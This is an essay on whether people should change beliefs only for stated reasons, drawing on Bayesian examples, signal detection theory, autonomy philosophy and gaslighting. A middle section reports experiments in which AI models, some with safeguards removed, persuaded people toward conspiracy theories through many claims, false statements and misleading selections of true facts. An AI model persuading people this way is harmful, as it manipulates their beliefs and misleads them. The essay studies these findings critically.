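If Ruth can't keep every influence out, she might still be able to correct for the ones that get in. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), set out what this requires. She must be aware of the unwanted influence, want to correct for it, know which way and how far it pushed her, and have enough control over her judgement to make the correction.

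Ruth could fail at every point to guard against the influence of the dinner conversation. She enjoyed the stories about the treasurer and the builder and may never connect them with her opinion of Colin. If someone points out the connection, she may not want to hear it, because she likes the host and thinks of herself as a good judge of people.

Even if she wants to correct her opinion, she may not know in which direction. The stories might have made Colin look worse by association, or better by comparison, because one hotel bill seems trivial next to a treasurer who emptied the account. In that case, lowering her estimate would add to the error. If she gets the direction right, she still has to guess the size. Suppose she is at 50% and the right answer is 33%. If she thinks the stories added 5 points, she will stop at 45%. If she thinks they added 30, she will go back to 20% and discount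 the hotel bill along with the stories. If she correctly guesses 17, she may write down "33%" but still feel just as suspicious when Colin hands her a receipt.

Under the explicit-reasons rule, Ruth doesn't have to guess how much the stories moved her, because she can start again from 20% and adjust only for the hotel bill. But the stories may have affected how suspicious she finds the bill.

Ruth can check that without relying on introspection, by asking people who haven't spent the evening hearing about fraud. She could ask the accounts department how often honest people claim a bill twice by mistake. She could also describe the double claim to her sister, leaving out the stories and Colin's name, and ask how suspicious it sounds.

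### Agreeing without believing

Reasons can also fail to change a belief that they ought to change. Suppose the accounts department tells Ruth on Monday that Colin had repaid the hotel bill the next morning without being asked. She sincerely says that this settles the matter, but on Tuesday she catches herself counting his receipts. Similarly, the people who judged suicide notes accepted that their scores were false but went on rating themselves by them.

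A person may accept an argument aloud for reasons that have little to do with its merits. She may want the conversation to end, or be reluctant to admit that she didn't understand someone she respects. She may also have an objection that sounds too silly to raise. If Ruth thinks that a guilty man would repay the money quickly to cover his tracks, but is ashamed of being so suspicious, she will concede the point without mentioning her suspicion, and she will keep it because nobody had the chance to answer it.

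The rule doesn't detect this failure, because Ruth has stated a good reason and announced the right conclusion. Her notes could even make it worse, because if she writes "back to 20%" on the grounds that the evidence supports it, she will record a change of mind that never happened. She would learn more by asking herself what she would do now. If she still wouldn't let Colin run the holiday fund, but would have before the dinner, when her credence was 20%, it probably hasn't come back down.

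Ruth can't tell from her reluctance to change her mind whether she is being stubborn or has noticed a real flaw. Alexander also keeps his views after granting that arguments about ancient history sound right, but he knows he hasn't changed his mind, while Ruth thinks she has. She could tell the accounts department, "I can't fault that, but I notice I'm still suspicious." They could then ask why, and she might have to say the silly objection out loud.

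## Does a demand for reasons keep out bad influence and let in good?

Suppose the host tells no stories about treasurers, never repeats himself and serves little wine. He tries to change Ruth's mind only by giving her reasons, and everything he says is true. No influence now bypasses the explicit-reasons rule, because each one is an explicit reason. The rule could still serve Ruth badly if it let in reasons that shouldn't change her mind or kept out influences that should.

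### How the speaker chose what to say

A coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 70% of the time, and a listener thinks the two are equally likely. A speaker tosses it ten times where she can't see, and truthfully names three tosses that came up heads. Her conclusion should depend on how he picked those three.

If he picked the three tosses at random, his report should raise her credence that the coin is weighted from 50% to 73%. Three tosses all land heads 34.3% of the time (0.7³) with the weighted coin and 12.5% of the time (0.5³) with the fair one, so his report is about 2.7 times as likely if the coin is weighted.

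If he wants her to believe that the coin is weighted, he will name three heads whenever there are at least three. Ten tosses include at least three heads 94.5% of the time with the fair coin and 99.8% with the weighted one. He would very likely have named three heads with either coin, so her confidence that the coin is weighted should rise only to about 51%.

She should draw the opposite conclusion if he would have named every head he had. Three heads would then mean seven tails, which is about 13 times as likely with the fair coin, so her credence should fall to 7%.

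Usually she won't know how he chose. If she thinks he is as likely to have picked at random as to have looked for three heads, she should move to about 56%. This is much closer to 51% than to 73% because someone looking for three heads nearly always finds them, so his report should raise her estimate of the chance that he was looking from 50% to about 81%.

The hotel bill has the same problem. Ruth reached 33% by treating the bill as something she happened to hear about. Suppose instead that the host had looked for eight kinds of irregularity, such as missing receipts and first-class train tickets. Suppose also that these are independent and that each, like double claims, is true of one in five dishonest colleagues and one in ten honest ones. He would then have found something to report about 57% of honest colleagues and 83% of dishonest ones. If he would have mentioned just one irregularity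 whenever he found any, Ruth should go from 20% to only about 27%. If he would have mentioned everything he found, and mentioned only the hotel bill, she should end at about 18%, slightly less suspicious of Colin than before.

The fourth step of Ruth's routine can mislead her here. In that step she asks whether a reason would persuade her if someone else gave it, which removes the effect of the host's charm but also hides the fact that he went looking for evidence. If her sister had come across the bill by accident, it would justify 33%. Ruth therefore also has to ask what the host would have told her if Colin were honest.

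A defender of the rule can add that question, since Ruth can state the answer as a reason. But checking the host's facts won't help her answer it, because they are all true. She has to learn what he left out. She could ask him what he knows in Colin's favour, or talk to someone who wants to defend Colin. If one speaker names every head and another names every tail, together they reveal all ten tosses, even though neither is impartial.

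### Persuasion by many facts

Experiments with AI language models are useful here because researchers can choose which side the persuader takes and later check everything it said. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told the models to argue for a particular position and asked people to rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

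Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Some techniques that persuasion researchers favour, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the models to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

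The number of checkable claims seemed to matter most, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. People apparently changed their views in response to something that at least looked like a reason, which a defender of the rule might welcome, but many of the claims were wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

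The extra persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the experimenters told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Perhaps a model that has to produce many factual claims in nine minutes runs short of accurate ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They shifted listeners' views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

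The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Its slower, shorter replies could also explain this, rather than the drop in claims. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and also predicted which groups of people were most persuasive.

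Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were also associated just as strongly as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners could barely tell when an AI or a person was misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's impression that the persuader "lied or made things up".

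Given these results, the rule would be hard to apply during a conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would leave Ruth about 23 seconds to judge each one, even if she did nothing else. And if she found that every claim was true, they could still be a one-sided selection, just as a speaker who has tossed a coin a thousand times can report 37 heads and leave out the tails. A model trained on a vast amount of text can probably find 37 facts to support almost any position.

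In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is some reason to wait before acting on a new opinion, though people presumably forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

### Facts that lead towards and away from the truth

These experiments can't show whether listeners sorted good influence from bad, because most political issues have no agreed answer. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to showing this.

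Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then tried to talk them out of it by answering that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded two months later.

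*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached a warning to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. They report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating them when it issued the notice. Other experiments support the main finding. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, for example, reports a substantial reduction in belief among 1,224 people who had endorsed such a theory.

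People in these conversations do seem to change their minds because of facts. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The AI reduced belief when it announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when it was brief, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no effect only when it was told to persuade people without giving counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on special respect for machines.

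In the 2026 version of *Just the Facts*, people who had become less confident in their theory overwhelmingly said that facts, evidence and logic had persuaded them. People can sincerely explain a change by reasons that didn't cause it, so these reports are weaker evidence than the test in which the experimenters removed the factual counterevidence and the effect disappeared.

These results are encouraging for the rule, because people demanded evidence, or at least responded to it, and became less confident of theories that were mostly false. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Each participant chose a theory she was unsure about. An automated check rated 91% of these theories false. For the first three experiments, the table gives the average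 change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the AI's claims that were clearly false when it argued for a theory.

| | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

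In the first two rows, people moved about as far towards a theory as away from it. They rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and as containing more new information, when it argued for the theory, although the paper reports higher overall ratings across all four experiments for an AI that argued against. Large changes were somewhat more often away from a theory than towards it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

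The third row shows that a speaker's honesty helps only partly. Part of the fall to 4.6 points came from conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory at all. When it did, it kept 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had when it was free to lie. It could still pick suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false one. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and the host does it too if he mentions the hotel bill without the repayment.

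After the conversations in the first experiment, people had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and heard its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. Such a correction helps Ruth only if somebody who knows what the host got wrong is willing to tell her.

People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models, even though three of them had raised private belief substantially. Ruth might therefore ask whether she would repeat the host's claim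 to a colleague who could check it. But people may keep quiet about conspiracy theories out of embarrassment, which would also stop them from repeating an embarrassing truth.

Listeners do pay some attention to a speaker's record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that had been helpful in earlier rounds persuaded people more than unhelpful ones. Relying on an assistant's record is sensible, but it also meant that a helpful assistant could persuade people of a wrong answer. Assistants showed no sign of being more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones.

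### Better judgement or more caution

Suppose a listener accepts 90% of the sound influences she meets and 60% of the manipulative ones. After a bad experience, those rates fall to 61% and 23%. She lets in far less manipulation, but this doesn't necessarily mean her judgement has improved, because she also rejects many more sound influences.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for reading radar screens, separates two things that could have changed. Each influence leaves the listener with some impression of how sound it is. Sound influences make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and she accepts whatever makes an impression above some threshold. Her discrimination is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds vary equally in a bell curve, that distance is

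d′ = z(share of sound influences accepted) − z(share of manipulative influences accepted)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| | Sound accepted | Manipulative accepted | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.0 |
| After becoming stricter | 61% | 23% | 38 points | 1.0 |
| With better judgement instead | 90% | 24% | 66 points | 2.0 |

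The stricter listener has only raised her threshold by one standard deviation. She is no better at telling the two kinds apart, although the gap between her acceptance rates for them has grown from 30 points to 38. That gap is therefore a misleading measure of her judgement.

Being stricter can still be worthwhile. Suppose Ruth hears 100 things about her colleagues and 10 of them are manipulative. If she becomes stricter, she rejects about 4 more manipulative ones and about 26 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a manipulative one does at least seven times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. If half of what she hears is manipulative, she rejects about 18 more manipulative ones and about 14 more sound ones, which is worthwhile even if the harm is slightly smaller than the good. So it makes sense for her to be stricter with people who are more likely to manipulate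 her, such as a host who has a grudge, than with her sister.

The explicit-reasons rule may change both how much Ruth rejects and how well she tells good influence from bad. Suppose people who mean well can give a good reason for 60% of the sound things they tell her, and the rest are hunches. If the host relies on insinuation, perhaps only 10% of his manipulative remarks come with a reason that would satisfy her. The rule then lets in 60% of the good and 10% of the bad, so it sorts well. But the barrister might find a satisfying reason for 95% of his manipulative remarks. The rule would then let in a larger share of the bad than of the good, and Ruth would do better to accept remarks at random.

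These percentages are invented, but a manipulator who knows the rule can prepare for it. The added question about what he would have said otherwise gives Ruth some protection if she can answer it.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning about AI persuasion made people more resistant to a chatbot arguing against their views. But people would also be more resistant if they discounted everything the chatbot said. To learn whether a warning improves judgement, researchers need to test how it affects people's responses to good arguments too.

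### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Psychologists have tried to teach people directly to tell good influence from bad through "inoculation", which shows them weak examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. The best-known method is *Bad News*, an online game that teaches the tricks of fake news by having players use them. *Good News about Bad News* found that playing the game lowered people's ratings of the reliability of misleading headlines by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with a control group. That is a large effect for research on resisting persuasion, but it could also occur if players had become suspicious of all headlines.

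In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed several earlier experiments to see whether players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones or just more suspicious. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, they found that *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, had only made players call more headlines of both kinds false. In 2024 Hoes and colleagues found a related problem with fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In surveys in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, these made people less willing to believe true claims as well as false ones.

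The largest analysis since then reached a different conclusion about inoculation. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reads this as a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis.

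But the dispute isn't over. Another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, also used signal detection and concluded that inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) tested the game on true and fake headlines from India and found no evidence that it helped people tell them apart.

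One reason for the disagreement may be that "misinformation" can mean either manipulative posts or false ones. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* points out that researchers have mostly chosen test posts because they used a manipulative technique, not because they were false. Someone could learn to spot emotional language without getting better at spotting calmly worded falsehoods. Whether the training seems to work would then depend on which posts the experimenters chose.

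Even the narrower skill would be useful to Ruth. If she had learned to recognise guilt by association, she might have noticed what the host was doing when he moved from the crooked builder to Colin. It would help her much less with the hotel bill, because a true sentence about a bill looks the same whether or not the speaker has left out the repayment.

Good corrections don't seem to teach people to judge claims for themselves, either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people believed false claims less after discussing them with an AI, but showed no lasting improvement in telling true from false on their own.

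### Asking more of unwelcome reasons

A person can also apply the rule more strictly to conclusions she dislikes. If Ruth is fond of Colin, she may accept "he returned an overpayment" at once, but ask for dates, amounts and a copy of the receipt when somebody mentions the hotel bill.

Accepting welcome reasons more readily than unwelcome ones can do a lot of damage even when the evidence is fair. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that Colin is honest. She then hears ten independent reasons to think him honest, each strong enough to double the odds, and ten to think him dishonest, each strong enough to halve them. They cancel out, so she should stay at 20%. If she welcomes the reasons to think him dishonest and accepts nine of them, but only six of the others, she will end at about 3%. Her notes will contain a good reason for every change, and quite possibly a fair criticism of each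 reason she rejected.

Research on political news suggests that political bias more often makes people doubt truths they dislike than believe falsehoods they like. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* summarises this work by Bertram Gawronski, Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng, who used signal detection to study how people judge true and false information. They conclude that people are quite good at telling the two apart, but that political bias pervades their judgements.

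People are quite good at judging headlines, but listeners in the conspiracy experiments had a harder task. They were talking to a skilled advocate about a theory they had picked because they were unsure of it, and they moved as far towards the theory as away from it. A headline is easier to judge if one already knows something about the subject, or if the headline is absurd.

Some suspicion of unwelcome claims is reasonable. If Ruth has worked beside Colin for years and a stranger calls him a thief, she has grounds to doubt the stranger as well as the claim. She should also need stronger evidence to be convinced of something she initially thinks unlikely, but her starting credence of 20% already accounts for that. If she also demands better proof of each reason against him only to protect her good opinion of him, she counts her years with him twice.

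The rule makes this easier in one respect, because a stated reason nearly always contains something to criticise. Ruth can guard against it by imagining that the same evidence pointed the other way. For example, she can ask herself whether she would have wanted to see the paperwork if an equally sketchy report had said that Colin once turned down a bribe.

### Has anyone tested the rule?

None of these experiments told people to change their minds only for reasons they could state and had judged good, and nobody seems to have published one that did. The nearest evidence comes from *Just the facts*, where the experimenters asked people in one of eight versions of the conversation to debate the AI. Debating presumably made them look harder at the AI's reasons, and the AI still reduced their belief in the conspiracy theory, so demanding reasons needn't keep out good influence. But the AI argued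 against a conspiracy theory in every version, so the experiment couldn't show whether debating also protects people from bad arguments.

Researchers could test the rule by adapting the 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories. An AI would argue for a conspiracy theory with half the participants and against it with the other half. Within each half, some people would have to write down their reason for any change in belief, and judge that reason, before rating their belief again. Their beliefs would change less in both directions if the rule only made them stricter, but if it improved their judgement, they would resist arguments for false theories and still respond to arguments against them.

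A fair test would also need some persuaders who knew about the rule and had time to prepare for it, and some well-informed people who can't explain their opinions. Following the rule means ignoring the second group, and an experiment in which everyone gives reasons would not measure that loss.

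## Is a belief changed without reasons less one's own?

Even if a fair test found that the explicit-reasons rule didn't make people's beliefs more accurate, Ruth might still want to follow it, because she wants her opinion of Colin to be her own and not the host's. Whether the rule helps with that depends on what makes a belief a person's own. Philosophers have developed most of their answers by thinking about desires, and some of those answers fit beliefs badly.

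### Four accounts

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. By this test, the craving an addict acts on is his own if he is glad of it, but not if he hates it.

Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, doubt that this carries over to beliefs, because wanting to have a belief "sounds more like wishful thinking than identification". If Ruth would rather think well of Colin, she doesn't want any of her new suspicion, even the part that rests on the hotel bill, while a rival who longed to see him disgraced would want all of it. Michael Bratman's version extends to beliefs more easily. It counts a belief as a person's own if she has a policy of treating what she believes as a reason. Ruth would own her suspicion if she made a policy of reasoning from it, for instance when deciding who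 should run the holiday fund. But she could do that whether the suspicion came from the bill or from the builder. A person can also reason from something she doesn't believe, as a barrister does with a client's innocence.

Christine Korsgaard says in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that someone who feels an impulse to believe can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to believe. Ruth would endorse the pull of the hotel bill and reject the pull of the fraud stories. This is close to the routine for the explicit-reasons rule, though Ruth might also endorse a hunch. If she senses that the host is lying, and such feelings have usually proved right, she can stand by this one without knowing what caused it. A defender of the rule can accept that too, since a good record is a reason she can state, but the two views differ when she has no record to go on.

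John Christman's test is whether a person would have resisted the process had she attended to it, and he adds two conditions. As Mele quotes them, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. If Ruth had noticed at dinner that the stories were changing her belief, but let it happen because she had drunk three glasses of wine and didn't want a quarrel, that wouldn't make the change her own.

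*Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) is about desires, but Christman hoped to cover many other psychological states. He mentions a person who loves being able to play the piano but hates how a crotchety old teacher taught her. Similarly, if Ruth's first boss taught her to read accounts by humiliating her, she could resent every lesson and still keep everything she learned. The humiliation has no bearing on whether he was right about accounts.

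His 2009 version, according to Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), instead tests whether the person would feel alienated from a value or commitment after sustained reflection on its history, meaning that she couldn't fit it into an acceptable story of her life. Quante argues that on the most charitable reading only deep alienation counts, which makes the condition too weak. It would certainly be too weak for the dinner. Ruth would feel foolish on learning that a story about a builder had changed her mind, but she could fit that into her life story without much trouble. The 1991 version suits small changes of belief better.

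In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele compares two philosophers. Ann came to value hard work through her own choices and reflection. Beth was more easy-going until brainwashers secretly gave her Ann's values. The two may now think alike, but Mele holds that Beth's new values aren't autonomously hers, because the process bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her practically unable to give the values up. It would be different if she had arranged the brainwashing herself.

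The fraud stories may have bypassed Ruth's judgement, but if she can drop the extra 17 points once her sister mentions them, the host has done her little harm by this standard. If she knows the stories prove nothing and is still at 50% in the spring, her case is more like Beth's. Mele also describes a king whose staff decide what information reaches him. If the host kept quiet about Colin's repayment, Ruth was in the king's position, since she reasoned properly from what the host chose to tell her.

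Sayre-McCord and Smith prefer to separate whether a belief is a person's own from whether she holds it autonomously. They call a belief her own if it is robust, meaning that it would survive new experience, information and reflection. If a mother would go on thinking her son is a responsible supermarket worker whatever anyone told her, that belief is her own, even if it is wishful thinking. By this measure, neither 20% nor 50% is very much Ruth's own, because one evening was enough to move her. Her faith in handwriting analysis is more her own than either. So a belief that changed without reasons can become thoroughly a person's own, even if she did not govern the change.

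### Endorsement before and after

Suppose Ruth dines with the host every week for two years. By the end she thinks most of her colleagues are crooks, and she is grateful to him for showing her this. If her present approval were enough to make his influence legitimate, a manipulator could make his own influence legitimate by manipulating people until they approved of it. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, makes this objection to accounts like Frankfurt's. A person's attitudes towards her own desires may also come from indoctrination, so they can't guarantee that those desires are her own.

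Frankfurt has to accept this result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, on accounts that ask only whether a person's motives fit her present point of view, it doesn't matter where that point of view came from. Korsgaard would tell Ruth to keep reflecting. When G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who sincerely endorses his code, she answered that the man would give it up if he reflected far enough. That helps only if the host hasn't damaged Ruth's ability to reflect. If his circle treats doubt as disloyalty, she will have learned to stop reflecting before she gets that far.

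Christman and Mele can discount Ruth's gratitude if the dinners damaged her ability to question what she learned there. Christman's later version also requires that her reflection hold up under a variety of conditions. She could test this by asking herself what she thinks of those two years while sitting at the host's table, then at her sister's, then after a month away from both. If she approves only at the host's table, she should discount the approval. Even so, she may not see what happened to her. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the problem that such accounts seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

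Asking Ruth's earlier self avoids most of this, but an earlier self can also reject improvements. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire values they don't yet have. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, though she can't yet hear why. She judges herself by the standards of the listener she hopes to become. The reasons she fully understands, such as wanting a good grade, don't explain all her effort. Callard says she also acts on a "proleptic" reason, one she knows she grasps only in part and expects to understand better later.

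Frankfurt can explain part of this, since the student already wants to love music. Her case is harder for Korsgaard if endorsement has to come from who the student is now, because the student is still trying to become a lover of music. Christman and Mele handle her case well, because they don't require her to approve of the result beforehand, and she attends to the process and uses her own capacities throughout. They could also approve of unsought growth, as when someone moves abroad and gradually loses a prejudice. Callard's account doesn't cover that case, because aspiration is something a person works at.

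But a recruit to a cult could describe herself exactly as the student does. She too is working hard towards an understanding she has only glimpsed, under teachers who say it will come.

With beliefs, a test can sometimes distinguish the two. A trainee auditor is told that a set of accounts "looks wrong" when she can see nothing odd in it. She takes this on trust, but after three years she should catch errors she used to miss, and even an auditor who dislikes her teacher could confirm it. Similarly, if the host has taught Ruth to recognise crooks, she should now be better than she was at predicting whose expense claims will fail an audit. The Ruth of two years ago could have agreed to that test, and the Ruth of today has no good reason to refuse it, so it can settle the matter without favouring either. But nobody tests most of what people learn about one another, and no test could show that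 the student was right to love music.

### When an influence goes unnoticed

Critics of influence without stated reasons usually object that it bypasses judgement. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear, without removing any or changing the incentives much. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics contrasts two ways to get a friend to save more for her retirement: doing the sums with her, or changing the default on her form and counting on her to accept it. On this view, only the first treats her as a thinking being.

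Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that the second way usually gives her a reason too, because people take a default as a recommendation. He discusses an experiment in which 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient they had read about. When they learned instead that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, but Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. He also argues that a surgeon can implicitly recommend an operation through wording, by saying that 90% of patients survive, and that a patient who takes the hint isn't being irrational.

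Both sides think autonomy involves governing oneself by reasons. They disagree about whether a mental process can count as a person's own judgement when she doesn't notice it. The critics assume that only conscious deliberation counts, while Levy includes any process whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons, whether or not she could recognise those reasons.

Levy argues mainly against John Doris, who holds that an influence defeats a person's agency if she wouldn't accept it as a reason once she knew about it. Levy objects that this makes her untrained opinion decisive, when she may be wrong about which influences carry information. The same objection applies to the working test of endorsement. Ruth disowns the effect of the fraud stories, but perhaps she had correctly taken them as a hint without realizing it.

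The stories, with Colin's name in between, justify the move from 33% to 50% only if the host would be twice as likely to tell them when Colin is dishonest as when he is honest. That might be true if the host chooses his anecdotes with care, but not if he has told these at every dinner since his bookkeeper robbed him. Ruth could therefore ask what she would think if she learned that every guest hears about the builder. If she would go back to 33%, she was probably taking a hint, and Levy has described her fairly. If she would stay at 50%, the stories may have worked in some other way, though people also keep believing conclusions they drew from explicit evidence after that evidence has been discredited.

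Levy makes a good case that reasons can influence people without being noticed, but that doesn't mean Ruth should leave them unnoticed. If the host had said he thought Colin was a thief, she would have asked how he knew. By hinting, he avoids that question. Levy also grants that a nudge can subvert autonomy by presenting a bad reason, much as a lie does. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, adds that even when a nudged person reasons well, the nudge's designer can count on her to guide herself towards his ends. A host who knows that polite guests pick up hints can steer them this way without saying anything false.

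Some influences are hard to describe as hints. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives the example of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, which gives no information about whether the food is healthy. Levy could say that the position suggests a recommendation, but if every effective arrangement counts as a recommendation, his claim risks becoming true by definition. He needs cases where people ignore the arrangement once they know it carries no information. One piece of evidence he offers of this kind is that the order of names on a ballot matters much less to voters who know something about the candidates.

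### Needing other people

So far Ruth has been protecting her judgement from other people. Many feminist philosophers have objected to this picture of autonomy. Stoljar (2024), in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, says early feminist writers distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to promote a "masculinist" ideal of the person. Others kept the idea but argued that autonomy is relational. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person needs self-respect and self-trust to form her own point of view, and other people can stop her from developing these attitudes.

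The explicit-reasons rule allows Ruth to depend on people. She accepted the hotel bill on the host's word, and "my sister is usually right about this" is a reason she can state. But the rule may change whom she depends on. Suppose her sister says that Ruth hasn't been herself since she started going to those dinners, but can't explain what she means. Ruth asks for an example, finds it trivial and forgets about it. After this has happened four or five times, her sister stops mentioning it. The host, who argued for a living, always has an example ready. Ruth would end up in the host's company and cut off from her sister, who knows her well but argues badly.

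She can correct for this by looking at her sister's record. If her sister has had five such worries in ten years and four proved right, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 5 in 7 chance, or about 71%, of proving right. That is an excellent reason to take the worry seriously, even if her sister doesn't explain it. Baumann (2008) suggests that any theory of autonomy should describe a condition worth having. If Ruth listened only to people who could defend their opinions on the spot, she would be more independent of her sister, but it is hard to see what she would gain.

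The rule can't give someone self-trust. To weigh her sister's record against the host's, Ruth has to believe she can compare them. Someone who has lost that belief may need another person to take her seriously for a while before any routine can help her.

### Gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is going mad. When she notices the lamps dimming, he tells her she is imagining it. In an influential 2014 philosophical account, Kate Abramson says that gaslighters want the other person not only to obey but to stop regarding herself as someone whose view of things counts. Lauren Leydon-Hardy similarly says in the Prindle Institute's *Predatory Grooming and Epistemology with Lauren Leydon-Hardy* (2023) that grooming by sexual predators can interfere with how a person thinks about herself and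 the world, a harm she calls "epistemic infringement".

The rule is a good defence against the simpler kind of gaslighting. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that the host called Colin slippery, and the host now denies it. He would certainly deny it if he hadn't said it, and suppose there is a 60% chance that he would deny it even if he had. His denial should lower her confidence to about 92%. Nine more denials should hardly change it, because a man who has denied something once will go on denying it whether or not he said it. If she counted each denial as new evidence, ten of them would lower her confidence to about 10%. Under the rule, she asks what he has added since last time, which is nothing. "You're too sensitive" adds nothing either, since it isn't about what he said.

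A more skilful manipulator gives reasons. Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, quotes Saba Fatima on women of colour in universities who hear one banal explanation after another for slights they have noticed, until they stop believing their own perceptions. Someone who changes her beliefs only when given reasons is still vulnerable to this, because each explanation may be reasonable. Suppose a woman notices ten slights, and a colleague explains each of them away with an 80% chance of being right. If the explanations are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. She could accept that each explanation is probably right and still have good grounds for thinking that something was wrong, but to see this she has to judge the ten slights together, and he will discuss only one at a time.

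He can also ask her for reasons she doesn't have yet. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes Carmita Wood, who worked for a Cornell professor in the 1970s. The professor repeatedly touched her and once kissed her against her will. She became ill, failed to get a transfer and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could give only "personal" reasons for leaving, and the office rejected her claim. The term "sexual harassment" came into use when she and other women met to compare what had happened to them. Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in shared concepts leaves a group unable to make sense of its own experience.

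The explicit-reasons rule could have worked badly for Wood. Its fourth step is to check whether a reason would persuade if someone else gave it, and many people in her office might have called the man's behaviour flirting. Ruth's practice of dropping unexplained changes in belief after a few days would have been worse, because Wood needed months and other people's help to find the right words.

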